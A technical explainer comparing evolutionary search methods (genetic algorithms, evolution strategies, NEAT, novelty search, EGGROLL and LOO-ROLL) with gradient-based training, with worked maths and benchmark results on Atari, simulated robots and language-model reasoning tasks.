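# Evolutionary search as an alternative to gradient-based training for AI agents, and whether it could produce moral behaviour

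## What is evolutionary search, and how does it differ from training by gradients?

Evolutionary search is a family of methods in which a program makes many randomly varied candidates, scores each one, and builds the next round from those that scored well. Engineers have used it since the 1960s on problems such as the shape of wings. AI researchers use it to produce agents, which are programs that receive information about a situation and choose actions in it. Most AI agents today come instead from gradient-based training, which uses calculus to work out how to change each adjustable number inside the agent to improve its score.

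Interest in evolutionary search comes partly from its performance and partly from biology. Natural selection produced animals that cooperate, share food and punish cheats, so it is reasonable to ask whether selection among artificial agents could produce moral behaviour, or something close to it.

### Policies, parameters and scores

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into what it does. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The thermostat observes the room's temperature, can turn the heater on or off, and earns one point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. "Heater on below 70°F, off otherwise" is a policy, and probably a decent one, though a room that warms slowly might need a different threshold.

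That rule fits on one line, but nobody can write the corresponding rule for playing a video game from the pixels on the screen. Researchers instead use a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between. The numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs are its parameters, or weights, and changing them changes the behaviour. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) evolved networks with over four million parameters to play Atari games, and large language models have billions. A language model is also a policy: it observes a prompt, and its action is the next token (a word or part of a word) or, in most training set-ups, the whole reply.

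The score for behaviour is called the reward in reinforcement learning, where it may arrive at every step, and the fitness in evolutionary work, where it is a total for the whole candidate. Felipe Such and colleagues used the final game score as the fitness.

### One round of training, three ways

Supervised learning needs examples, and somebody has to supply the right answer for each one. Suppose a language model has to complete the sentence "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a probability of 20%. The training program computes a loss, which falls as the probability of the right token rises. For language models, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. Backpropagation then applies the chain rule backwards through the layers of the network to calculate a derivative for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter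 alone increased slightly. The program adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to more examples. This training signal is very rich because every token comes with its correct answer.

Reinforcement learning does not need them. The agent tries actions, the environment returns a reward, and the program makes the actions that went well more probable. An untrained thermostat might turn the heater on half the time at 65°F. If turning it on earned more reward than usual, the program raises that probability. The program still uses calculus to adjust the network, but it cannot differentiate the room or the rules of an Atari game. Instead, it differentiates the probability that the network gave to the sampled action, and scales the adjustment according to the reward. These methods are called policy gradients, and two of them recur throughout the literature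 on language models.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) proposed PPO, which takes several gradient steps on each batch of sampled actions. It weights each action by its advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Repeated steps on the same data can wreck a policy, so PPO removes any further gain from moving an action's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value at the start of the batch.

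When training a language model, PPO normally also trains a second network of about the same size to predict rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes this second network. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question and calculates each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

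Evolutionary search is cruder than training by gradients. Such and colleagues tested a deliberately simple version on thirteen Atari games. Each round had a population of 1,000 candidate neural networks. Each network played and received a single score, called its fitness. In the selection step, only the top scorers became parents. The program then made each child by copying a randomly chosen parent and adding a little random noise to every parameter, which is called mutation. These children filled the next generation, except for one place reserved for an exact copy of the best network so far. Because Atari play involves chance, a mediocre network can get a high score by luck, so the program tested each of the ten best candidates on 30 more episodes before choosing the best one.

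That loop doesn't record which moves helped or which of the four million parameters were responsible. A mutation that improves play at the start of a game and spoils it later is judged only by its net effect. Backpropagation provides much more information, so many researchers expected evolutionary search to be hopeless for large networks. But evolutionary search doesn't depend on how the candidate works inside. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out that it can improve systems with discrete parts, through which no derivative exists.

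Evolutionary search is more similar to reinforcement learning than it looks. Both learn from scores, and neither needs a correct answer for every example or a formula for the environment. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the two differ in where they add randomness. Policy gradient methods add it to the actions, so one network tries different actions, while evolutionary search adds it to the parameters, which creates different networks that each behave in their own way.

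GRPO is a good test of this distinction because it treats rewards almost the same way as the method that *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied to language models. Both subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. In GRPO, the group is several answers from one model. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, and training makes the tokens of the successful answer more likely and those of the other three less likely. In the paper's experiments on arithmetic puzzles, the group is 30 slightly different models. Each model always picks its most probable next token, so any difference in reward must come from the parameters, and the method can use that difference without identifying which token caused it.

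### The main families of evolutionary methods

Evolutionary search has more than one origin. Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel met in 1963 as engineering students in Berlin and later developed evolution strategies. Rechenberg's group tried these on aerodynamic design. In the United States, John Holland developed genetic algorithms and set out their theory in *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* (1975).

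The Atari experiment above used a **genetic algorithm**, which keeps a population of separate candidates and makes mutated copies of the best ones. Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which loosely imitates sexual reproduction by combining parts of two parents in one child. Such and colleagues left crossover out for simplicity.

An **evolution strategy** (ES), in the form now common for neural networks, keeps one central set of parameters. In every round the program makes noisy copies of it, scores them, and moves the centre toward the copies that scored well. Only the centre carries over to the next round. The number of copies ranges from 30 in the work of Qiu and colleagues to more than a million in that of Sarkar and colleagues. Some versions also adjust the noise itself. The best known, CMA-ES, keeps track of which parameters should vary together, and Salimans and colleagues describe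 it as extremely successful on problems with a small or moderate number of parameters. For a network of four million parameters, the full table of pairwise relations would have 16 trillion entries, so work on large networks uses simpler noise.

Sources disagree somewhat over whether an evolution strategy is an alternative to gradients. *Deep Neuroevolution* classes it as a gradient-based method, because the weighted noise adds up to an approximate gradient, and reserves "gradient-free" for genetic algorithms. *Natural Evolution Strategies* (2011) presents the approach as "black-box" optimization, which requires only fitness values at chosen points. Both descriptions are right, since an evolution strategy may approximate a gradient, but does so by scoring whole candidates without taking a derivative through any of them. Evolution strategies belong with evolutionary search in a comparison with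 backpropagation, because what matters there is that they don't take those derivatives.

**Neuroevolution** means evolving neural networks, and can include their structure as well as their weights. The classic example is NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002. NEAT starts with small networks that connect inputs directly to outputs. A mutation may alter a weight, add a connection, or insert a new neuron into an existing connection. NEAT gives each new connection a historical number so that crossover can line up the matching parts of two differently shaped parents. It also groups similar networks into species, and networks compete mostly within their own species. Without this protection, a new structure would usually die out at once, because it tends to perform worse until later mutations tune its weights.

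**Searches for diversity** change what counts as fitness. A reward can be deceptive. In a maze, for example, a candidate that always moves closer to the exit may reach a dead end because the real route first leads away. Novelty search therefore ignores the reward and selects candidates that do something new. The researcher first chooses how to describe behaviour, for instance by where in the maze the agent finishes. Such and colleagues gave each candidate a 1% chance of entering an archive, and measured its novelty as its average distance from the 25 most similar behaviours in the archive or the current population. They left the rest of the genetic algorithm unchanged.

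The candidate can also be **a prompt or a program** rather than a set of numbers, with a language model writing the variations. Qiu and colleagues mention work on both, along with attempts to merge existing language models by evolution. Selection works as usual, but mutation is now guided by the language model's knowledge. A language model that rewrites a program draws on a great deal of human code, so its proposals are far more likely to run than random edits.

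### Measuring how far a model has moved

Any method that pursues a score can drag a language model a long way from its original behaviour, including behaviour worth keeping. The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained model with output probabilities P and an original model with probabilities Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x.

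For example, if a question can be answered yes or no, the original model might give each answer a 50% probability, and the trained model might give yes 90% and no 10%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If training had only moved the probabilities to 60% and 40%, the divergence would be about 0.02. It is zero if the two models give the same probabilities.

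The measure is deliberately asymmetrical. As Lambert explains, the penalty grows large when the new model puts substantial probability on something that was very unlikely under the old one. Suppose the original model answered yes 99% of the time and the trained one does so half the time. The divergence is now about 1.61, over four times the first figure, although the probability of yes has moved by 49 percentage points instead of 40.

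Reinforcement learning for language models commonly subtracts the divergence, multiplied by a constant, from the objective. *DeepSeekMath* set that constant at 0.04. A larger constant keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward. The divergence can be used equally well with an evolved model, because it compares only output probabilities, regardless of how the new parameters were found.

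### How to search and what to score

All these methods work in much the same way wherever the score comes from. GRPO, for example, runs equally well on two very different kinds of reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether the answer to a mathematical problem is correct, without using human preferences. The training target, meaning what the score measures, differs between the two even though the algorithm is the same.

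The same goes for evolution. Qiu and colleagues scored their models on whether they solved the puzzles, but their procedure accepts any reward function. With a model of human moral approval as the reward, it would also produce models that people approve of, or at least that the reward model scores highly. Gradient training, meanwhile, doesn't have to depend on human opinion. Schulman and colleagues used PPO to make simulated robots run, and the simulator's physics determined how well they did. So we can't tell whether human judgements shaped a model just from whether it was evolved or trained by gradients.

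Human judgements can also enter evolutionary search by routes other than the score. The language models that Qiu and colleagues evolved had already been trained on human text and instructions before evolution began. When a language model proposes the changes, its own training influences them. Somebody also always picks the fitness function, just as a person set the thermostat to 70°F because they found that comfortable. Picking the fitness function is a weaker influence than the others. A designer who rewards agents for surviving in a simulated world has made a choice about that world without specifying which conduct is right.

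For the question about morality, the natural comparison is between agents that evolved under pressure to survive and language models that learned from human ratings. These differ in both search method and training target, so either could explain a difference in behaviour.

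## How does an evolution strategy improve a network without computing derivatives?

An evolution strategy can move its central set of parameters in a useful direction because the scores of the noisy copies can be combined to estimate the slope of a blurred version of the fitness function. The blurring can change which solutions the search finds.

### The estimate

Write θ for the parameters and F(θ) for the fitness of a network that has them. Let ε be a list of random numbers, one per parameter, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The noise scale σ sets how far the copies stray from the centre. An evolution strategy tries to increase

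J(θ) = E[ F(θ + σε) ],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of ε. So J is the expected fitness of a noisy copy.

The gradient of J is the list of its slopes, one per parameter. To find it, think of J as a sum over all possible networks z, in which each network's fitness counts in proportion to the probability that the noise lands on it. Moving θ changes these probabilities but leaves the fitness of each network alone, so only the probabilities need a derivative. For normal noise, that derivative is the probability density itself times (z − θ)/σ². Since z = θ + σε, the factor equals ε/σ, and therefore

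∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ F(θ + σε) · ε ].

In practice the program draws N noise vectors, multiplies each one by the fitness of the network copy it perturbed, averages the results and divides by σ. It then moves θ a small step in that direction. The only information the calculation needs about the network is the fitness of each copy.

Suppose the fitness is f(x, y) = −(x − 1)² − (y − 2)², which peaks at (1, 2), and the search starts from (0, 0), where the gradient is (2, 4). Take σ = 0.1 and let the first noise vector be (1, 1). The copy at (0.1, 0.1) scores −4.42, so the formula gives (−44.2, −44.2), which points away from the peak even though the copy scored better than the starting point. This happens because every score near the start is roughly −5, and this shared offset is much larger than the differences between copies. The offset's effect would cancel over many samples, because the noise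 averages to zero, but that could take a very long time.

Salimans and colleagues avoid the problem with mirrored sampling. They score each noise vector together with its negative and divide the difference between the two scores by 2σ. The copy at (−0.1, −0.1) scores −5.62, which is 1.20 lower than the copy at (0.1, 0.1). The slope along (1, 1) is therefore 1.20/0.2 = 6, and this pair contributes (6, 6). Along (1, −1), the two scores are −5.22 and −4.82, so the slope is −2 and the pair contributes (−2, 2). The two contributions average to (2, 4), the true gradient.

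The answer is exact here because the function is quadratic and the two directions are at right angles. Random directions would give the right answer only on average. Qiu and colleagues remove the offset another way, by subtracting the average score of all the copies. Salimans and colleagues also replace the raw scores with their ranks, so that one copy with an extremely high score can't dominate the update.

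A genetic algorithm without crossover that kept only one parent would use the same four scores to choose (0.1, 0.1). It would discard the other three copies, so the search would first move along the diagonal. The evolution strategy also uses the poor scores. It calculates that changing y affects the score twice as much as changing x, and moves directly toward the peak.

### What the blurring does

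Many scores have no useful slope. Suppose an agent with a single parameter scores 1 if the parameter is above 0 and 0 otherwise. At −0.5 the slope is zero, so ordinary gradient ascent cannot improve the parameter. With noise of σ = 0.5, however, about 16% of the copies land above 0. J is then 0.16 and rises smoothly as the parameter increases, with a slope of about 0.48. Game-playing agents have the same difficulty when they always choose the action their network rates highest, because a small change in the weights has no effect unless it changes which action that is.

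The noise has to be large enough for some copies to land on the other side of the step. With σ = 0.05, a copy would have to land ten standard deviations from the centre, so in practice the search would never find the higher score.

Blurring also changes which solutions look good, because the search favours a centre whose neighbours do well on average. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on two-dimensional functions in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. One of them, the Donut, rises toward a central peak, but fitness drops to zero right around the peak, leaving a hole surrounded by a high ring. With σ = 0.16, the evolution strategy moved its centre into the hole, where fitness is lowest, because so many of the copies around it landed on the ring. With σ = 0.002, it stopped at the edge of the hole, as gradient ascent did.

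Their other functions show that this can help or hurt. On one, a strip of zero fitness separated the start from a better region. A strategy with σ = 0.18 crossed the strip, but stayed where it was when the researchers removed the better region. Gradient ascent with momentum, which keeps some of its earlier speed, crossed in both cases and so ended up at zero fitness in the second. On another function, fitness rose along a narrowing path. Gradient ascent reached the end, but a strategy with σ = 0.12 stalled because too many of its copies landed outside the path.

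Lehman and colleagues then tested whether the effect appears in a real network. They trained controllers with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk, using an evolution strategy, a mutation-only genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy gradient method that preceded PPO. They took ten controllers from each method, all scoring around 6,000, and made 1,000 copies of each with noise added to the weights. They then divided the median score of the copies by the original controller's score. The evolution-strategy controllers kept significantly more of their performance than those from either other method.

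The genetic algorithm is the most informative comparison, since it uses the same kind of random noise. It had a population of 12,501, of which the top 5% survived. Its mutations had to be about nine times smaller than the evolution strategy's noise (0.00224 against 0.02), because larger ones destroyed too many of the offspring. Even under mutations this small, its controllers were more fragile than those of TRPO, which adds no noise to the weights. The evolution strategy's robustness therefore comes from scoring the whole neighbourhood with noise of a fixed size, not from random variation alone. This is robustness to changes in the weights, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether it carries over to new opponents or other kinds of noise.

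Researchers disagree about how deep this difference goes. The traditional way to estimate a gradient from scores is finite differences, which means nudging the parameters by a tiny amount and dividing the change in score by the size of the nudge. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that the two estimates become the same when the network has many parameters and the population is large. The proof relies on random vectors with many entries all having nearly the same length. But its nudges are as long as the noise in the evolution strategy, whereas Lehman and colleagues compared the strategy with tiny nudges, so both results can hold. Robustness depends on the size of the noise, whether the formula is called an evolution strategy or finite differences.

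Large noise does not always matter either. In the worked example, blurring lowers J by 2σ² everywhere and leaves the peak at (1, 2). Blurring a quadratic function does not change its gradient, however large σ is, so a preference for robust solutions can arise only in landscapes with a more complicated shape.

### How can so few samples be enough?

A large network can move in an enormous number of directions, and an evolution strategy samples very few of them. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect for a fitness function that is linear around θ by splitting the update into a part along the true gradient and a part at right angles to it. With step size α and the score normalisation that Qiu and colleagues use, the part along the gradient has an expected length of α for any number of copies N. The part at right angles is noise with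 a length of about α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of parameters. Averaging more copies cancels more of this noise.

By Pythagoras, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about

√( N / (N + d) ).

The cosine between the update and the true gradient is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For 30 copies of a model with four billion parameters, it is roughly 0.00009, so the update moves about 11,500 times further at right angles to the gradient than along it.

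In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured this on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Backpropagation gives the true gradient in that task, so they could compare the estimate with it at every update. With 10,000 copies of a network of 3.27 million parameters, the correlation averaged 3.9%, while the formula gives 5.5%. They used raw scores without subtracting an average, which probably explains part of the gap.

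After 2,000 updates, the network recognised 96.99% of the digits correctly, against 98.69% for backpropagation over the same number of updates. Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the true gradient until its correlation fell to the same level, and the resulting learning curve was almost identical to the evolution strategy's. At their small noise scale, the evolution strategy behaved like very noisy gradient descent. Its estimates required a lot of computation, with 10,000 evaluations for every update.

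A poor cosine is tolerable if most sideways movement does little harm. The difficulty of the problem depends on how many directions affect the score. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and the evolution strategy behaves exactly as before once the noise scale and learning rate are halved.

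Experiments on language models fit this account. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares populations of 8 to 64 model copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave much more similar results. If the number of parameters determined the required population, the larger models should have needed more copies.

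Dailey and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each update used 30 copies with σ = 0.001. Partway through training, nearly every copy scored worse than the central model in round after round, yet the central model kept improving.

The explanation is that averaging cancels much of the noise. In their settings, the update is about 11 times shorter than the distance from the centre to any one copy, but its expected movement along the gradient is still half of what a single copy typically moves along that line, forwards or backwards. Near a rounded peak, the damage from moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, so the update causes less than a hundredth of the damage that a copy's move does.

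Although the copies all perform badly, comparing them can still reveal which direction is better. Because they all lie at nearly the same distance from the centre, they suffer similar damage, and the gradient accounts for much of the difference between them. Dailey and colleagues checked this by scoring 300 directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at a large distance also tended to do relatively well at a small one.

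With smaller noise (σ of 0.0001 or 0.00025), more copies beat the centre, but training made much less progress because the differences in score were too small to distinguish from random variation in the evaluations. Following only the best of the 30 copies, with the step shortened to the length of a normal update, also improved the model, but less than using the weighted average of all 30. A genetic algorithm that kept the better of parent and child would have left the parent unchanged in many of these rounds, and would have needed smaller mutations to make progress.

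### Sending scores instead of gradients

Copies don't depend on each other, so many computers can score them at the same time. But every computer then needs the noise that all the others used, and each noise vector is as large as the network.

Salimans and colleagues solved this with shared random seeds. A computer generates random numbers with a fixed formula that starts from a number called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. Each machine has the seeds of all the others. After scoring its own copy, it sends out only the score, regenerates every machine's noise from the seeds, and makes the same update as the others. For a network with four million parameters stored at 32 bits each, a score takes up four bytes, compared with 16 megabytes for a gradient. Sending so little data made it practical to use 1,440 processor cores across 80 machines, with little time lost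 on the updates.

### EGGROLL and low-rank noise

Using seeds means the machines need little communication, but running the copies is still slow on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large networks. A GPU is fast when it can load a matrix of weights once and multiply many inputs by it. If every copy has its own matrix, the chip spends most of its time moving numbers in memory.

Sarkar and colleagues deal with this by giving the noise a simpler structure. Their method, EGGROLL, replaces a full matrix of random numbers with

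E = ABᵀ / √r,

where the weight matrix has m rows and n columns, A is a random m-by-r matrix and B is a random n-by-r matrix. The number r is the rank of the noise, and dividing by √r keeps its variance the same at every rank. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full noise requires 16.8 million random numbers. At rank 1, A and B are just two lists of 4,096, or 8,192 numbers in all.

The saving in computation comes from the way the noise passes through the network. If M is the central weight matrix and u is an input to that layer, the output of a noisy copy is

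(M + σE)u = Mu + (σ/√r) · A(Bᵀu).

All the copies share M, so the GPU can compute Mu for the whole population in one multiplication. At rank 1, each copy's correction takes only a dot product of B and u, which then multiplies A. Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold speed-up for billion-parameter models with large populations, with training reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without training.

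As before, the final step is to multiply each noise matrix by its fitness and average the results. A single rank-1 matrix can change the weights only in a very restricted way, but a sum of thousands of different ones doesn't have this restriction. In all the main experiments, the population was large enough for the combined update to reach full rank.

Sarkar and colleagues also prove that an evolution strategy turns into ordinary gradient ascent as the number of parameters d grows, provided that σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. A noise vector with d entries has a length of about σ√d, which must go to zero for the copies to stay close to the centre. If σ shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√d, the update can keep some effects of the more complicated shape of the landscape. If σ shrinks more slowly, the update grows without limit for some smooth functions. The proof assumes that the fitness is smooth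 close to the centre, though it may jump elsewhere, and that the parameters and gradient don't grow with d. Low-rank noise needs a somewhat stricter condition, but under it even rank-1 noise gives the ordinary gradient in the limit.

The robustness that Lehman and colleagues found should therefore fade as the noise becomes small enough. But the theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't establish whether σ = 0.001 is small enough for a particular language model. Measurements by Dailey and colleagues suggest it often isn't, since noise of that size lowered every copy's score well below the centre's.

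One of the EGGROLL experiments trained a small language model from scratch using only 8-bit integers. The model has six layers and no activation functions, the simple non-linear steps between layers in an ordinary network. Its non-linearity comes instead from replacing any result outside the 8-bit range with the nearest value inside it. Backpropagation is hard to use in such a model because rounding leaves no useful derivatives. With 1,048,576 copies per update, the model reached a loss of 3.40 bits per byte of text, where lower is better and pure guessing among 256 values would give 8. A transformer (the usual design for language models) with the same number of layers and width reached 3.58 with backpropagation.

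The experiment shows that selection on scores alone can train a language model from random weights, including one that backpropagation can't easily handle. The population has to be very large, though, and a population of two did much worse. The comparison doesn't show that evolution is the better way to train language models. The evolved model took around 180 times as many GPU-hours, the two networks had different designs, and the baseline used plain stochastic gradient descent. Both models are tiny, and weak by modern standards. Both runs also used the same small batch of 16 text sequences per update, which favours a method that can spend extra computation on the same data.

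On 16 game and control tasks, EGGROLL did better than the method of Salimans and colleagues on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two, often in much less time. Sarkar and colleagues also converted a seven-billion-parameter language model to 8-bit integers, which left it unable to solve any of the GSM8K problems. They then evolved it to reduce the KL divergence from the original model, and it could again solve some of them. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical reasoning improved from 13% to 30% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Comparisons with GRPO on such tasks also depend on how much computing each method needs and how it affects the model's other abilities.

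### What low-rank noise costs, and LOO-ROLL

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, study EGGROLL at the low ranks and noise scales that people use, rather than in the limit. They find that the average update is a filtered version of the blurred gradient. The filter weakens the components along which fitness varies fastest, some more than others, so the update can point in a different direction from the gradient.

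This can be serious in principle. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a function of a 2-by-2 matrix on which rank-1 EGGROLL, started slightly to one side of a peak, moves away from it, while rank-2 EGGROLL moves back toward it. But the example needs noise that reaches far outside the region where the function is roughly quadratic, and on quadratic functions the average update is exactly right at every rank.

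For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, rank-1 noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of the gradient estimate. The increase is larger for small matrices, as Kaya and Hashemi confirmed on 16-by-16 blocks of a language model, where rank-1 noise raised the squared error by about 26%. With N = 8,192 mirrored directions and d = 256 parameters per block, the cosine similarity between the estimate and the backpropagated gradient was between 0.980 and 0.984, close to the 0.985 predicted by √(N/(N + d)).

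The noise scale, σ, matters far more than the rank. Raising σ from 0.001 to 0.004 cut the average reward by 70% to 100% in the smaller language models tested. Raising the rank from 1 to 8 gave no reliable benefit and made each update 12% to 25% slower.

They also noticed that EGGROLL spends two evaluations on every direction, because it uses mirrored pairs. Their alternative, LOO-ROLL (for "leave one out"), scores each direction once and subtracts the average score of the *other* copies:

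g = (1/(Nσ)) · Σ Eₛ (Fₛ − average of the other scores),

where Eₛ is the noise of copy s and Fₛ is its fitness. Take the four scores from the worked example as if they came from independent directions. The first is −4.42 and the other three average −5.22, so the first copy's noise gets a weight of 0.80. Leaving out a copy's own score means that the subtracted average doesn't depend on that copy's noise. It therefore removes the offset without changing the update on average. The saved evaluations can pay for twice as many directions, and in tests on two blocks of a language model this cut the squared error of the estimate by about half.

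Mirrored pairs may also be less useful for language models because, if a model randomly samples a new answer for each evaluation, the two scores in a pair differ partly by chance. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* finds that subtracting one score from the other doesn't reliably cancel this variation, except at small noise scales.

Kaya and Hashemi compared LOO-ROLL with EGGROLL in 14 training settings, on models of up to 14 billion parameters. With equal running time, LOO-ROLL did significantly better in 11 settings, or nine after correcting for multiple comparisons, and significantly worse in none. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 65.9% to 80.0% for an eight-billion-parameter model. When both methods had the same number of evaluations, there was no clear difference in 13 of the 14 settings, even though LOO-ROLL had the more accurate estimate. LOO-ROLL did better in equal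 time because it made more updates. In one 29-hour comparison on the largest model, it made about 523, compared with 200 for EGGROLL. The tests covered two model families and three kinds of task, and used EGGROLL's learning rate and noise scale.

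## How do agents evolved from scratch compare with agents trained by gradients?

On video games and simulated robots, agents evolved from random weights often do about as well as agents trained by gradients. They usually need more experience, but can gain it quickly because many computers can score candidates at once. Two sets of experiments showed this in 2017. Since then, gradient-based methods have also become highly parallel, and evolution has done well on tasks that change during training.

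### More experience in less time

Salimans and colleagues first compared their evolution strategy with TRPO on simulated robots. They trained TRPO for five million time steps and counted how many steps the evolution strategy needed to reach the same score. It needed 30% as many steps as TRPO on a swimming robot and 58% as many on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner. It needed about seven times as many on the hopper and about eight times as many on the walker, both of which can easily fall over.

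"Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning" evolved agents for 51 Atari games and compared them with published results for A3C, a policy gradient method in which several copies of the agent play at the same time. The evolution strategy scored higher on 23 games and lower on 28. It used a billion frames of play per game, about three times as many as A3C, but total computation was similar because an evolution strategy doesn't need backpropagation or a second network to predict rewards. Training took an hour per game on 720 processor cores, compared with a day for A3C.

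The gain in speed was clearest on a simulated humanoid that had to learn to walk. On one 18-core machine, the evolution strategy took about 11 hours, roughly the same as reinforcement learning. On 1,440 cores it took ten minutes. Using more trials to finish sooner makes sense in a simulator, where extra trials require only computing time, but it makes less sense on a physical robot, which has to carry out each one.

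Gradient-based methods can now also trade more experience for faster training. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares PPO, running in 2,048 copies of an environment at once, with SAC and TD-MPC2, which learn more from each step of experience. PPO often reached high scores sooner, although it needed more experience. SAC and TD-MPC2 ran with their default settings, so the result reflects typical use rather than the fastest possible version of each method.

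### Credit for single actions and for whole episodes

An evolution strategy uses only the total score of an episode. This discards useful information when rewards arrive soon after the actions that earned them, but the approach can help when episodes are long. A policy gradient method makes a random choice at every step and uses the rewards to estimate which choices helped. If it uses only the total score, the noise in its gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. An evolution strategy makes one random draw per episode, when it perturbs the parameters, so longer episodes don't add noise in this way.

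Policy gradient methods can reduce the problem by discounting later rewards or by training a second network to predict future reward. Both can bias the estimate, particularly if an action has effects much later. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend evolution strategies for long episodes with delayed effects, where no good prediction of future reward is available. They also used an evolution strategy to train agents to play Pong, and varied how often the agents could act, from every frame to every fourth frame. The agents learned about equally fast in each case.

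Perturbing the parameters also changes how an agent explores. Each perturbed copy behaves consistently throughout an episode, whereas an agent that explores through random actions may try something once and then abandon it. On the humanoid, the evolution strategy produced sideways and backward gaits that never appeared with TRPO. On some Atari games, however, the perturbed networks tended to choose the same action whatever was on the screen. Salimans and colleagues had to add a form of normalisation that made the networks more sensitive to small differences between images, and they found the method brittle without changes like this.

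### What random search did on Atari

The genetic algorithm of Such and colleagues doesn't estimate a slope at all, so its results were more surprising. It had the best score on three of the thirteen Atari games they tested. The evolution strategy and DQN, a gradient-based method that learns to predict the future reward from each action, were also best on three games each, and A3C was best on four. For each method, the table shows one game on which it did best.

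| Method | Frames | Time | Frostbite | Asterix | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 200 million | 7–10 days | 797 | 4,359 | 7,259 | 5,861 |
| A3C | 1 billion | 4 days | 191 | 22,140 | 94 | 2,355 |
| Evolution strategy | 1 billion | 1 hour | 370 | 1,440 | 11,200 | 1,390 |
| Genetic algorithm | 1 billion | 1 or 4 hours | 4,536 | 1,850 | 3,790 | 798 |
| Random search | 1 billion | 1 or 4 hours | 1,164 | 1,197 | 1,099 | 503 |

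The one-hour runs used hundreds of processor cores, while the genetic algorithm's four-hour run used a single desktop with four GPUs. DQN trained on a fifth as many frames, and the comparison used its original version even though improved versions were available by then. Such and colleagues regard the game-by-game results as preliminary because they had too few runs to tell whether many of the differences were real.

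Random search, an important control, generates many networks with random weights and keeps the best, without making mutated copies of good ones. The genetic algorithm scored higher than random search on all thirteen games, significantly so on nine, so repeated selection and mutation helped. But random search beat DQN on three games, the evolution strategy on three and A3C on six.

Some of its networks played surprisingly well. In Frostbite, the player jumps between moving rows of ice to build an igloo, and earns a large reward for entering it. One random network made 17 jumps in a row, built the igloo and went straight in. Its median score over 200 new starts was 3,170, about four times DQN's average, so its success wasn't just luck with one starting position.

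The results suggest that some Atari games were easier than they had seemed, with good policies fairly common among random networks. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm beat DQN's final score in its first generation, before any selection. This weakens the case for evolution somewhat, because beating DQN on such games may not require a very effective search method. But it is also evidence that gradient-based methods can fail on easy tasks. Such and colleagues suggest that noisy gradient estimates or local optima (points where every small change makes the score worse) may have caused these failures.

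The genetic algorithm did much less well on the humanoid, where it took about 15 times longer than the evolution strategy to reach a slightly worse result. Such and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### When a higher score leads away from the solution

A deceptive objective, under which candidates on the way to a solution score worse than candidates that lead nowhere, can mislead a search even if it uses random mutation. Lehman and Stanley studied this problem in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011) with a simulated robot that could sense nearby walls and the direction of a goal. The robot's fitness depended on how close it was to the goal at the end of a run. They designed two mazes with dead ends close to the goal.

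Every search used NEAT and differed only in what it rewarded. One rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, another (novelty search) rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished, and a third assigned fitness at random. In the easier maze, the first two found a solution in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while rewarding closeness succeeded in only three, about the same as random fitness, which succeeded in four.

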